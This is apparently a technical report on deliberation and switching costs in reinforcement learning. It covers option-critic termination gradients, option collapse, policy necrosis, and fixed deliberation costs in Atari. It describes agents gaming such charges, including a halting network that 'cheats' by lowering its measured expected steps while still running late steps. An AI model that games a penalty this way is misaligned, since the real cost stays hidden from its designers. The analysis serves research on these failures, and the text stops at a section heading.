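# How learning agents game charges on deliberation, switching and halting

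## What it means to charge an agent for thinking, and how the charge can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. This goal doesn't account for computation, so two agents that make the same moves get the same score, even if one takes an hour over each move and the other a microsecond.

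The omission matters for agents that control how much they compute. Some decide when to stop and reconsider their actions, and others decide how many internal steps to run before they answer. Designers who want such agents to compute less usually subtract a charge for each reconsideration or step, but the agents often respond in unwanted ways. They reconsider at every moment, or never, or compute the same amount on every input, or move their computation to where the charge does not apply.

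### Agents with options

An option is a sub-policy that an agent can run for several steps in a row. A robot in a building might have one option for reaching the stairs and another for going down a floor, each covering hundreds of motor commands. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the framework in 1999, and *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), keeps their definition. An option has an initiation set (the states in which it may start), the sub-policy itself, and a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. If β is 0.1 in every state, an option lasts ten steps on average. Most work on option charges builds on the learning method in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), which lets every option start in every state, so options differ only in their sub-policies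 and β.

A policy over options sits above the options and chooses among them. The usual way of running the whole is call-and-return execution:

1. The policy over options looks at the current state and picks an option.
2. The option's sub-policy chooses an action, and the agent arrives in a new state.
3. The option stops with the probability that β assigns to that new state.
4. If it stops, the policy over options picks again, and may pick the same option. If it does not stop, the sub-policy chooses the next action.

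Options are attractive because one decision at the upper level covers many steps below. But as Klissarov and colleagues point out, the agent cannot change course in the middle of an option, even when the option has become a poor choice. An agent that seldom reconsiders deliberates less but may persist with an option too long. If it reconsiders at every step, the hierarchy effectively disappears.

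### Networks that decide when to halt

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of work on every input, however hard. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, repeat its internal step several times on the same element. After each repetition, an extra output unit produces a halting probability, and the network moves on once these probabilities add up to nearly one. Later designs keep this idea but implement it differently. *PonderNet* (2021), for instance, separates the number of steps the network runs in training from the halting rule that saves computation in use.

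Options and halting involve the same form of decision, although an option is a course of behaviour in the world and a halting network's repeated step is internal. At each moment the agent can carry on or do something else, and one of the two choices requires deliberation. The option agent deliberates when it stops its current option, and the halting network deliberates when it continues.

### The shared objective

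Most of the charges on deliberation fit one formula:

J = E[R] − c · E[N]

Here R is the reward from the task, N is the amount of thinking or switching, c is the charge per unit, and E is the expected value. For options, N counts terminations and c is the deliberation cost η. Halting networks learn by minimising an error, so the charge is added. They minimise the prediction error plus a time penalty τ times the ponder cost, which is roughly the number of internal steps.

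Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, arrive at this form by starting with the problem of maximising reward subject to a limit on total deliberation. Solving that problem directly requires linear programming, which is computationally demanding and does not suit agents that learn from raw experience, so they replace the limit with a charge. The replacement is standard mathematics, but it means the designer sets the rate at which thinking trades against reward rather than the amount of thinking, which now depends on what there is to gain in a given environment.

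### Why put a price on thinking at all

The simplest reason to charge an agent for thinking is that computation takes time and energy. Harb and colleagues place their charge in the tradition of bounded rationality, which goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s and asks what an agent with limited time, information and computing power can reasonably do. An agent without those limits would not need options, because primitive actions, the single steps that make up options, are enough to reach the best possible reward in any task of the usual kind. Options are therefore useful only if deciding uses up limited resources.

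An agent trained on reward alone will not learn to limit its deliberation. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a small theorem showing that, for a reasoner that updates its beliefs properly, a further free computation never has negative expected value for the decision. So an ideal reasoner with free computation never has a reason to stop. Learned systems show a similar tendency. Graves notes that a network under no limit tends to ponder each input for as long as it can, because this delays making an error. Bacon and colleagues found that options become shorter during training when reward is the only objective.

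Subtracting the cost of computation is an old remedy. The theory of rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1991, treats a computation as an action with a cost. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent chooses computations to maximise the reward of the resulting decisions minus the cost of the computations, and stops when none has positive net value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to the reasoning of language models.

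A well-known objection is that working out whether a computation is worth its charge takes another computation, which should also carry a charge, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises this regress against metareasoning as a general account of limited agents. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* offers one way out, which is to look for the best program a given machine can run over all the situations it will meet, rather than the best single decision. Learned halting and learned termination are similar in spirit, because the heavy optimisation happens during training and the agent consults only an easily computed output at run time, such as β or a halting probability. But the agent then follows whatever rule training produced, even if it is a bad one.

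If the charge reflects the true cost of a unit of computation, an agent that computes less to avoid it is behaving correctly. Graves observes that a known exchange rate between computing time and error, for example in money, would allow a principled choice of the charge τ. Without one, he sets τ by hand and finds that the network's behaviour is quite sensitive to it. With options, the charge can be even less closely tied to real computation. In the Atari agent that Harb and colleagues built, one network outputs the sub-policies, termination probabilities and option values together, so picking a new option can take hardly any extra computation. The charge η in that agent serves mainly to make options last longer.

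### A toy example

Suppose an agent can take any number of thinking steps before it answers, and it faces two inputs, one hard and one easy. On the hard input, the n-th step adds 0.5ⁿ to expected reward (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ...). On the easy input, the first step adds 0.9, the second adds 0.09 and further steps add nothing. Unlimited thinking therefore adds almost the same total on both, 1 on the hard input and 0.99 on the easy one. Because no step adds more than the one before, the best policy is to keep thinking as long as the next step adds more than the charge for it.

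| Setting | Steps on hard input | Net reward | Steps on easy input | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 0.1 | 3 | 0.575 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Price 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Rewards × 10, price 0.1 | 6 | 9.24 | 2 | 9.7 |

A charge of 0.1 per step works as a designer would hope. The agent stops after three steps on the hard input, because a fourth would add only 0.0625, and it takes fewer steps on the easy input.

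At a charge of 0.6, the pattern reverses. The agent stops thinking about the hard input, where even the first step adds only 0.5, but still thinks about the easy one. A uniform charge allocates thought by how much the next step adds rather than by difficulty, and on hard problems the gains often come slowly.

The last row keeps the price the same and multiplies all rewards by ten. The agent then thinks twice as much on both inputs, though neither has become harder. Keeping the original rewards and cutting the price to 0.01 would have had the same effect. Harb and colleagues found in practice that the effect of their charge depends on its ratio to the values of the states, so a game with many large rewards needs a larger η. A price that worked in one environment is therefore a poor guide to the right price in another.

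On another input, five steps of thought earn a reward of 1 and fewer than five earn nothing. At a charge of 0.1 per step, taking five steps is worthwhile because it leaves a net gain of 0.5. But one step loses 0.1 and two steps lose 0.2, so a learner that starts at zero steps and changes its behaviour a little at a time is charged for the extra steps without earning any reward.

Suppose the learner takes each next step with probability q, up to a maximum of five. Its expected net reward is q⁵ − 0.1(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵). This is 0 at q = 0, falls until about q = 0.53, then rises to 0.5 at q = 1. A learner that follows the slope upward ends at five steps if it starts above 0.53 and at none if it starts below.

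In metareasoning, the same difficulty is called myopia. *Search as Computation Allocation* contrasts the full value of a computation, which includes the benefit of later computations that build on it, with its myopic value, which assumes that the agent stops straight afterwards. On the five-step input, the first step has a net myopic value of −0.1 and a net full value of 0.5. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that stopping is optimal if an agent using the myopic rule would stop now and in every situation that further thought could lead to. The hard input meets this condition after three steps, but the five-step input fails it because an agent that had already taken four steps would take the fifth.

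### Three kinds of failure

Gaming here means scoring well on a penalised objective in a way that defeats the purpose of the penalty. Few papers use the word, and they describe different things going wrong with a charge. The classification below is this report's own.

(a) The true optimum of the penalised objective is degenerate. The agent has optimised the objective correctly, and the fault lies in the objective. The toy agent with a charge of 0.6 is an example, if 0.6 was a designer's guess and not the real cost of a step. So is an option agent with a charge of zero. It can stop at every step without penalty and always match the best reward, so the objective gives it no reason to prefer longer options. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) argues that training on reward alone pushes β steadily upwards, which leads to option collapse, where options end at almost every step. If the charge is too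 high, the optimum is instead to run one option nearly all the time.

Letting the agent learn the size of its own charge does not help by itself. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) explain in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* that the objective only subtracts the charge from the reward, so with behaviour held fixed, it is highest when the charge is zero and the objective equals the plain reward. They had to train the size of the charge on a separate target.

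(b) The measured charge falls while the real computation or switching does not. This can happen whenever N in the formula is a stand-in for what the designer cares about. Suppose the toy agent is charged for the probability-weighted average of its possible stopping times, but the machine always runs to the last of them. If the agent puts probability 0.98 on the first step and 0.02 on the sixth, it runs six steps and is charged for 1.1. Graves reports in a footnote that networks he trained to minimise expected halting time learned to "cheat" in this way while keeping the benefit of the late steps.

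(c) Training gets stuck in a degenerate region although a better solution exists, as with the five-step input. Strictly speaking, this is not gaming, because the agent scores worse on the penalised objective than it could. But it can look identical from outside. An agent that never thinks may be behaving optimally given the charge on thinking, or its training may have got stuck before reaching a better solution.

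On the five-step input, taking zero steps is a training failure if the charge is below 0.2 and the correct answer if it is above. A designer can tell which by scoring, on the same objective, a hand-made policy that always takes five steps. If that policy beats the trained agent, the training is at fault, and a different starting point may be enough to fix it. If it loses, better training will not bring the thinking back, and the charge has to change. This comparison does not help with (b), because the score looks excellent and only a count of the steps the machine actually ran will show the problem.

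## Option-critic without a switching charge: options that last one step

Without a switching charge, option-critic agents can learn options that last only one step. The designer chooses the number of options, and the agent uses the task reward to learn the sub-policy inside each option, each option's termination function β, and the policy over options. Before Bacon and colleagues published the method, most work on discovering options involved finding subgoals first and then training an option to reach each one, which could take as much data as solving the whole task.

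Option-critic is named after actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. In option-critic, the critic estimates Q(s, o), the reward to expect from running option o in state s and behaving as usual afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. After every action, the critic corrects this estimate. The agent then makes high-value actions more likely within the running option and moves that option's β up or down.

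Bacon and colleagues first tried the method in FourRooms, a small grid world in which doorways connect four rooms. After 1,000 episodes (attempts to reach the goal), they moved the goal. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options. With four or eight options, β tended to be highest near the doorways, where a human designer would probably have placed subgoals. Reward alone seemed enough to produce sensible options. But in their Atari experiments, the options became shorter because of the rule for updating β.

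### The termination gradient

Suppose the agent arrives in state s while option o is running. With probability 1 − β it carries on, which is worth Q(s, o). With probability β it stops and picks again, which is worth V(s), the value of the state under the policy over options. The value on arrival is therefore

U(o, s) = (1 − β) · Q(s, o) + β · V(s)

If Q and V stay fixed, raising β changes U at the rate V(s) − Q(s, o). This is minus the advantage, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), which measures how much better it is to stay with the option than to choose afresh. Q and V also depend on terminations further along, but each of those adds a term of the same form, so the full gradient is a sum over states and options:

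∂J/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s, o) · ∂β(s, o)/∂ϑ · A(s, o)

J is the expected reward, ϑ stands for the parameters of the termination functions, and μ(s, o) weights each pair by how often the agent arrives in s with o running, with later arrivals counting for less. β falls when the advantage is positive, meaning that staying with o is better than choosing again, and rises when staying is worse. Harb and colleagues note in *When Waiting is not an Option* that this update is a gradual version of an older rule, interruption, under which the agent drops an option as soon as Q(s, o) is below V(s).

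The problem with this way of learning when to stop is how it sets V. In the standard algorithm, the policy over options picks the option with the highest Q, apart from an occasional random pick, and the update takes V(s) to be that highest Q. No option is worth more than the best one, so the advantage is never positive, and the gradient can raise β or leave it unchanged but never lower it.

In *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost*, Harb, Bacon and Precup found that without a switching charge, their Atari agent soon learned to end its option at almost every step.

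### Two options worth 1.00 and 0.98

In this example, one state has two options, X worth 1.00 and Y worth 0.98. The table shows each option's advantage under different definitions of V.

| Definition of V | V | Advantage of X | Advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 1.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Average, picking X 95% of the time | 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.019 |
| Average, picking X 50% of the time | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

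In the first row, Y's β rises and X's β does not change. X's β stays at its starting value as long as the critic rates X the better option. In the FourRooms agent that value is 0.5, because all the weights start at zero. The critic's estimates fluctuate during training, though, and if X's estimate drops to 0.97 for a while, X has an advantage of −0.01 and its β rises. When the estimate recovers, the advantage returns to 0, and nothing lowers β again. Each temporary error in the critic's estimates therefore leaves options a little shorter. In a neural network, where states share weights, a rise in β in one state can also raise it in similar states.

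The drift can be slow. With the FourRooms learning rate of 0.25 and a constant gap of 0.02, Y's β takes about 2,700 updates in that state to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. This may be why β still differed between doorways and room interiors in the original demonstration.

Ammoura and colleagues trained an agent with four options for 5,000 episodes in their own version of Four Rooms, and repeated the training with ten different random seeds. After training, options lasted 1.46 steps on average. In an average episode of 26.6 steps, the agent stopped an option 17.1 times but switched to a different one only 7.4 times. After more than half of the stops, it chose the same option again, which does no harm when stopping carries no charge.

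In the other two rows of the table, the policy over options is stochastic and V is the average option value under that policy. X now has a positive advantage and lasts longer. Harb and colleagues tried learning a stochastic policy over options and saw terminations drop very early in training. They suspect that this hurt the agent because it committed to one option before it had learned the others. As the policy comes to pick X nearly always, the average approaches the maximum and X's advantage shrinks towards zero.

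Later papers report outcomes that match these two tendencies. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) describes option-critic as ending in either frequent switching or one dominant option. Klissarov and colleagues list the same two outcomes and call a general remedy an open problem. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) says options disappear because primitive actions are enough to get the best reward, but the one-sided update is needed to explain why training moves away from long options.

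Bacon and colleagues dealt with the shrinking of options in Atari by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. In the first row of the table, this would make the advantage +0.01 for X and −0.01 for Y, so X would last longer but the agent would still switch away from Y.

### Does the learned rule contribute anything?

*When Do Options Help?*, a preprint from September 2026, argues that learned terminations are not useful even before the options collapse. Its theory replaces the gradually changing β with the rule that β approaches, under which an option continues if Q(s, o) is strictly greater than V(s) and stops otherwise.

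The preprint first assumes that the termination test and the policy over options use the same value estimates, and that V is the highest of them. The current option's value can then equal V but never exceed it, so the rule ends the option at every step. The agent takes the same actions as an agent with β fixed at 1. Letting options continue on ties would change little, because an option whose value ties with V is already one of the best available.

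The values can differ, however, when the agent explores. A common way to explore is to add a bonus to the estimate of anything the agent has rarely tried, so that it gets another chance. Suppose the policy over options includes this bonus and the termination test does not. The preprint constructs a case with one state and two options, each with two actions:

1. Both actions of the good option pay 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions of the bad option always pay 1/2.
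2. The agent tries each action once, ending with the bad option. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option pay 0.
3. The critic then values the good option at 0 and the bad one at 1/2. The bonus eventually makes the policy over options favour the good option, but the test compares 1/2 with 0 and keeps the bad one running.
4. The agent never tries the good option again, so the estimate of 0 never improves. It loses 1/4 per step for ever.

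Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. In this case the learned rule has a regret of at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps, which grows in proportion to time. An agent that stops at every step has a regret of at most 64 ln T + 2.2. After a million steps, the learned rule's regret is at least 15,600, while the other agent's is at most about 890. Choosing a new option at the start of each episode doesn't generally help. In a two-step task from the preprint, the first state offers only the bad option, and the agent is again stuck with it when it reaches the second.

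The original 1999 work on options includes a theorem that interrupting an option when choosing again has a higher value than continuing can only improve behaviour, but the theorem assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options. In the case above, an unlucky estimate stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

The result is a worst case, and the preprint also gives a case where the learned rule does better. If the good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0 and the agent starts on the good one, the learned rule stays there, while the agent that always stops keeps going back to check the bad one. Option-critic also differs from the model in the proof, because it explores through occasional random picks instead of bonuses and its β is a probability that seldom blocks a new choice completely. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for return-trained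 termination, but it does not predict how much an ordinary option-critic agent will lose.

### Ending every option after one step

The preprint's experiments test the practical question in FourRooms, a grid with 104 free cells and the goal in the east doorway. They use five versions of the environment. In one, moves always work. In two others, the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2. In the last two, it jumps to a random cell anywhere on the grid with those same probabilities. For each condition, 350 agents train for 1,000 episodes, with matched seeds across conditions.

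One set of agents learns β in the usual way. The other has β fixed at 1, so every option lasts one step. If adding options helps because they can last many steps, the benefit should vanish in the second set. For the main comparison, every move carries a penalty of 1, and the score is the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The grid is small enough to compute this score exactly from the frozen agents, so the evaluation has no sampling noise.

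| Number of options | Steps, learned β | Steps, β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Both columns show the same eightfold improvement, and the 95% interval for the difference between them includes zero at every number of options. The advantage of eight options over one here therefore does not come from options lasting more than one step.

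With the original FourRooms reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the results depended on the number of options. With two options, learned termination took 11.6% to 23.8% fewer steps than fixed termination across all five versions. With four, the difference stayed within about 5% either way. With eight, learned termination took 11.1% to 37.0% more steps across all five versions. The preprint attributes the reversal to blocked exploration, which does little harm when there is one alternative to explore and more when there are seven.

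That explanation is plausible, but the gain with two options is evidence against the preprint's broader claim that learned termination contributes nothing, since none of the five intervals for that gain includes zero. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, while the agents were still learning and exploring, whereas the exact comparison in the table uses frozen agents and a different reward. They therefore don't show whether the two-option gain would persist under the original reward once training stopped. The results from neural-network versions are also inconclusive. With eight options, learned termination performed 29.0% better in one continuous environment and 16.4% worse in another, and both intervals include zero.

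### Policy necrosis

Longer options do not explain why having more options helps, so the preprint examines the options' sub-policies and finds that some have stopped learning, a condition it calls policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its sub-policy has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

The cause is a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly a sub-policy favours the actions it prefers. The original FourRooms agent uses a temperature of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.25, which together multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects the action probabilities. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions and one of them turns out 0.008 better than expected. A single update raises that action's probability above 0.7, and an advantage of 0.032 would raise it above 0.999.

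Early in training the critic's value estimates are unreliable, so the first action to look good may be a bad one. Once the option almost always takes that action, it rarely tries the others and the update for the chosen action shrinks towards zero, so the option stays stuck on it in that state. Bacon and colleagues had noticed that sub-policies quickly became deterministic in Atari, and they added a penalty there to discourage this.

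In the preprint's test of a repair, agents train for 500 episodes, and each is then copied exactly so that training can continue in two branches. One branch trains as before, while the other takes a random action 10% of the time. Both then go through the same evaluation, without random actions inside options, so any improvement must come from what the agent learned.

With a single option and the original reward, the unchanged branch ends at 306.7 expected steps and the repaired branch at 55.4. All 350 agents improve. The repaired branch improves quickly, reaching 156.1 steps after ten episodes and 76.6 after a hundred. With the penalty of 1 per move, single-option agents that explore in this way throughout training reach the goal in 36.5 steps, compared with 963.2 for those that do not.

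So one option can solve the task, although an agent with only one option has no other to switch to. In the two continuous environments, neural agents with one option averaged 977 and 970 steps without the extra exploration, and 299 and 250 with it. One of those environments used a temperature of 0.5, so the problem does not require the extreme FourRooms setting.

### Why extra options hid the fault

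Adding options helped a lot in FourRooms, even though one option can solve it, because different options fail in different states, so states where all of them fail become rare. The individual options do not improve. In the version with random jumps at probability 1/2, a typical option is necrotic in 59.0% of states when it is the only one and in 59.4% when there are eight.

| Number of options | States where every option is necrotic | States where the agent prefers a necrotic option although a usable one exists | Expected steps |
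|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

If the eight options failed independently, all would fail together in about 1.5% of states (0.594⁸). The measured rate was 3.9%, which is what 6.2 independent options would give. The preprint's summary, that K options are worth about K/2 independent ones, better fits its experiments with the original reward, where eight options were worth 4.1.

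The third column shows that with eight options, the agent still prefers a necrotic option in 42.7% of states where a usable one is available. The two columns together imply that its preferred option is usable in only 53% of states, compared with 41% for one option, yet the expected number of steps falls by more than three quarters. This is likely because the policy over options still picks at random 10% of the time, even in evaluation, which eventually lets the agent move on from any state with at least one usable option.

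Once extra exploration has fixed the sub-policies, adding options no longer helps. Under the original reward, the extra exploration cuts 251.2 steps with one option, 85.7 with two and 9.9 with four, but adds 3.9 with eight. When every move carries a penalty of 1, agents with the extra exploration take more steps as options are added, from 36.5 with one option to 85.0 with eight. Agents with more options spread the same training over more sub-policies, and their policy over options has to distinguish between more of them.

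It is uncertain how far this extends beyond FourRooms. The test for necrosis requires knowing the optimal actions in every state, which is possible only in small environments that can be solved exactly. The continuous environments keep the same floor plan, but there the preprint can only compare scores, not count necrotic states. It also doesn't show that necrosis explains the gains from options in Atari, where agents have used penalties against deterministic sub-policies from the start.

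### What shared weights change

The derivation of the termination gradient assumes that sub-policies, termination functions and the policy over options have separate parameters. This holds for FourRooms agents that store a table entry for each state. In Atari agents, the three components share most of a neural network, so an update meant for one of them also changes the others. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, work out the gradient for a single set of shared parameters θ. It is a weighted sum of three terms:

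- Sub-policy: ∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a)
- Policy over options: γ · β(s′, o) · ∂π_Ω(o′ | s′)/∂θ · Q(s′, o′)
- Termination: −γ · ∂β(s′, o)/∂θ · A(s′, o)

Here, a is the action, s′ is the next state, o′ is the option the agent may pick there, and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Q(s, o, a) is the value of taking action a inside option o. Pierre-Luc Bacon had derived nearly the same expression in his 2018 thesis, but Riemer and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation.

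The important change is the factor β in the second term, which weights each state by the probability that the option ends there. The policy over options matters only when an option ends, so it should learn most from states where that is likely. If β is 0.05 in the middle of a corridor and 0.9 at a door, the door counts 18 times as much. Earlier option-critic agents trained the policy over options equally on every state they visited.

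The correction doesn't prevent collapse. Its termination term keeps the same sign and advantage, so β still rises whenever another option looks better. If β reaches 1 everywhere, so does the new factor, and the corrected method differs little from the old one. Shared weights are therefore a problem mainly for agents that have already avoided collapse, and Riemer and colleagues needed a margin on the advantage to keep options long enough for the correction to matter. When they raised the margin in stages on three Atari games, the two methods performed almost identically while it was zero, and the old one became unstable at the highest setting. With a fixed margin of 0.3, the corrected method scored 791 against the old method's 619 on Alien and 91 against 33 on Boxing after 25 million training steps, averaged over ten runs.

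### Two different failures

Option-critic without a switching charge has two faults. The first is that its objective doesn't favour long options, because hand-made options that last longer can match the reward of the best one-step agent but never beat it. This makes option collapse a case of a degenerate optimum. The second is that the one-sided update pushes training towards short options, although long ones are equally good. Collapse isn't gaming in the strict sense, because there is no penalty for the agent to get around.

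Policy necrosis fails the same comparison. The repaired single-option agent earns more on the objective the stuck agent was trained on, so training missed a better solution. An observer who saw only the scores could easily mistake the stuck agent's lower score for evidence that the task needs several options.

A charge on switching addresses only the first fault. *When Do Options Help?* describes deliberation costs as stopgaps that keep β away from 1 without removing what drives it there. This seems too strong for a charge that counts in the objective, because stopping is then penalized and long and short options no longer tie. The preprint leaves the analysis of such charges to future work.

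But a charge might make necrosis worse. An agent with several damaged options copes partly by picking again often, since each pick is another chance to get an option that works in the current state. If the charge discourages switching, an option that keeps walking into a wall will run for longer before the agent tries another. Nobody appears to have measured this. A simple test would be to add a charge to the FourRooms agents before and after the repair.

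## A fixed deliberation cost in Atari and simulated locomotion

When stopping carries no penalty, long options earn no more reward than short ones, and the learning rule pushes β up. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb and colleagues favour longer options by subtracting a fixed deliberation cost η from the reward each time an option terminates. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018. Both versions use the same mathematics, but their Atari scores differ, and for one of the four games the scores support opposite conclusions.

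### From a limit to a margin

The derivation starts from a limit on deliberation. Let Q(s, o) be the expected reward from state s with option o running, as before, and let D(s, o) be the expected amount of deliberation from the same point on, with later deliberation counting for less. If α(s, o) is the probability that the agent starts in s with o, the problem is to

maximise Σ α(s, o) · Q(s, o), subject to Σ α(s, o) · D(s, o) ≤ k

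where k is the deliberation budget. The Lagrangian form, a standard way of turning a limit into a price, removes k and subtracts a charge:

J = Σ α(s, o) · [Q(s, o) − η · D(s, o)]

A full Lagrangian method would adjust η until the agent's deliberation fitted the budget k. Harb and colleagues set η by hand and never specify k, so the budget corresponding to a given η is unknown.

They then let D count terminations. When the agent arrives in a new state with o running, it stops with probability β, so the expected charge there is η · β. The agent pays for stopping, even if the policy over options then picks the same option again. With V as the value of choosing afresh and A = Q − V as the advantage of staying, the value on arrival becomes

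(1 − β) · Q + β · (V − η) = Q − β · (A + η)

Raising β changes this value at the rate −(A + η). The termination gradient therefore keeps its old form, with A + η in place of A:

∂J/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s, o) · ∂β(s, o)/∂ϑ · (A(s, o) + η)

The deliberation cost η acts as a margin on the advantage. The termination probability β falls while the running option is less than η worse than choosing again, and rises once it is more than η worse.

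In the earlier example, option X was worth 1.00 and option Y was worth 0.98. A margin η of 0.01 made X last longer, but the agent still left Y. Raising η to 0.03 makes A + η positive for both options (0.03 for X and 0.01 for Y), so the agent tends to stay with whichever option it is running.

The margin η also protects options from errors in the critic's estimates. An error smaller than η doesn't raise β. A larger error does, but later updates bring β back down, which they never do without a charge.

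In exchange, the agent sometimes overcommits to an option. At η = 0.03, an agent running Y gives up 0.02 of value to avoid a charge of 0.03. This is correct if choosing an option really uses that much computation, but it is a small loss if choosing takes almost none, as in the Atari agent. With exact values, the loss stays below η because the agent drops any option that falls further behind.

Longer options also spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ in every state, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), and Harb and colleagues put its average charge per step at

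η · (1 − γκ)

With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step (κ = 0) incurs a penalty of η per step. The penalty falls to about 0.11η per step at κ = 0.9 and about 0.02η at κ = 0.99. An option with κ = 1 never terminates, so it incurs no penalty, but the formula gives 0.01η because it includes one penalty of η for every option execution.

### How far ahead the charge looks

The charge can have a discount, λ, separate from the discount γ on rewards. If λ equals γ, future charges are discounted like future rewards, and Q and V both include them. If λ is 0, only the charge for stopping now counts. The margin η remains, but the advantage is computed from reward alone.

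An agent with λ = 0 therefore ignores whether one termination now could save several later. Suppose an agent reaches a fork while running option X. Staying with X leads to a route that requires three option changes, while switching to option Y leads to an equally rewarding route that requires no further changes. With η = 0.02 and no discounting, staying with X incurs total charges of 0.06 and switching to Y incurs 0.02. Under λ = γ, the advantage of X includes the later charges and is −0.06, so A + η is −0.04 and β rises. Under λ = 0, the advantage is 0 and A + η is +0.02, so β falls and the agent takes the route with the higher total charge.

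Harb and colleagues still consider λ = 0 useful, because the critic then has to learn only the values of the original reward. Predicting a long series of future charges is harder, and they suggest matching λ to what the network can represent. The 0.01 margin that Bacon and colleagues had added in their Atari agents is the λ = 0 case.

With λ = γ, the rewards the critic learns from must also include the charge. The algorithm printed by Harb and colleagues adds η to the reward after a termination, although their derivation subtracts it. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but anyone who implements the algorithm as printed will train the critic on rewards that include a bonus for each termination.

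### Two sets of Atari scores

The experiments used an option-critic agent built on A3C, a method in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared network. The agent usually ran in 16 threads and picked a random option 10% of the time. Harb and colleagues trained it on four games with charges of up to 0.03, a range they chose to suit the general scale of the values in these games.

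Without a charge, the average termination probability quickly reached 100%. Raising the charge η lowered it, by amounts that varied across games. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent trained with a charge kept its options for long stretches and ended them at intersections, which are natural places to make a decision. It also used each option only in particular situations.

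The table gives the final scores. The first number in each cell comes from the preprint and the second, rounded, from the published version.

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 / 503 | 1,950 / 7,543 | 395 / 366 | 2,625 / 12,254 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.010 | 535 / 830 | 4,700 / 6,170 | 421 / 399 | 19,805 / 25,310 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.020 | 880 / 799 | 5,400 / 7,799 | 430 / 390 | 20,100 / 22,692 |
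| λ = 0, η = 0.030 | 854 / 808 | 3,000 / 4,986 | 363 / 382 | 13,490 / 20,766 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.005 | 323 / 776 | 3,200 / 5,327 | 407 / 386 | 0 / 10,753 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.010 | 421 / 809 | 700 / 6,851 | 182 / 396 | 13,835 / 26,911 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.015 | 650 / 810 | 3,500 / 5,830 | 416 / 373 | 14,275 / 24,737 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.020 | 285 / 742 | 6,800 / 6,335 | 383 / 384 | 13,970 / 28,844 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.025 | 777 / 780 | 8,700 / 4,798 | 414 / 378 | 13,630 / 24,974 |
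| λ = γ, η = 0.030 | 567 / 765 | 2,450 / 4,840 | 392 / 377 | 19,745 / 19,849 |

In the preprint, a charge with λ = 0 appears to raise scores substantially. At η = 0.02, Amidar's score rises from 512 to 880 and Hero's from 2,625 to 20,100, although Hero's falls back to 13,490 at η = 0.03. With λ = γ the scores are erratic: Hero scores 0 at η = 0.005 and 13,835 at η = 0.010, and Asterix scores range from 700 to 8,700. The preprint doesn't report the number of runs or include error bars, so these jumps may come from chance in training rather than from the charge.

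The published scores, which are averages over five runs but still have no error bars, support that suspicion. Hero's 0 becomes 10,753, and the range for Asterix with λ = γ narrows to 4,798–6,851. The uncharged agent's score also changes, nearly quadrupling in Asterix. As a result, eight of the nine charged settings beat the uncharged agent in the preprint's Asterix scores, but eight lose to it in the published ones.

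A charge probably helped in two of the four games, Amidar and Hero. In the published scores, every charged setting beat the uncharged agent in Amidar, by 47% to 65%, and eight of nine did in Hero, by 62% to 135%. All nine also beat it in Breakout, but only by 2% to 9%, which could easily be noise with five runs.

The scores do not show that the resulting options were useful. Constant switching may harm an agent, and a charge would then raise the score by stopping it, whatever the options had learned. Harb and colleagues quote scores for A3C without options of 28,766 in Hero, 552 in Breakout and only 284 in Amidar. The best charged agents scored 28,844 in Hero and 399 in Breakout. The paper warns that the A3C scores come from different starting positions and may not be directly comparable.

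### What happens when rewards are larger

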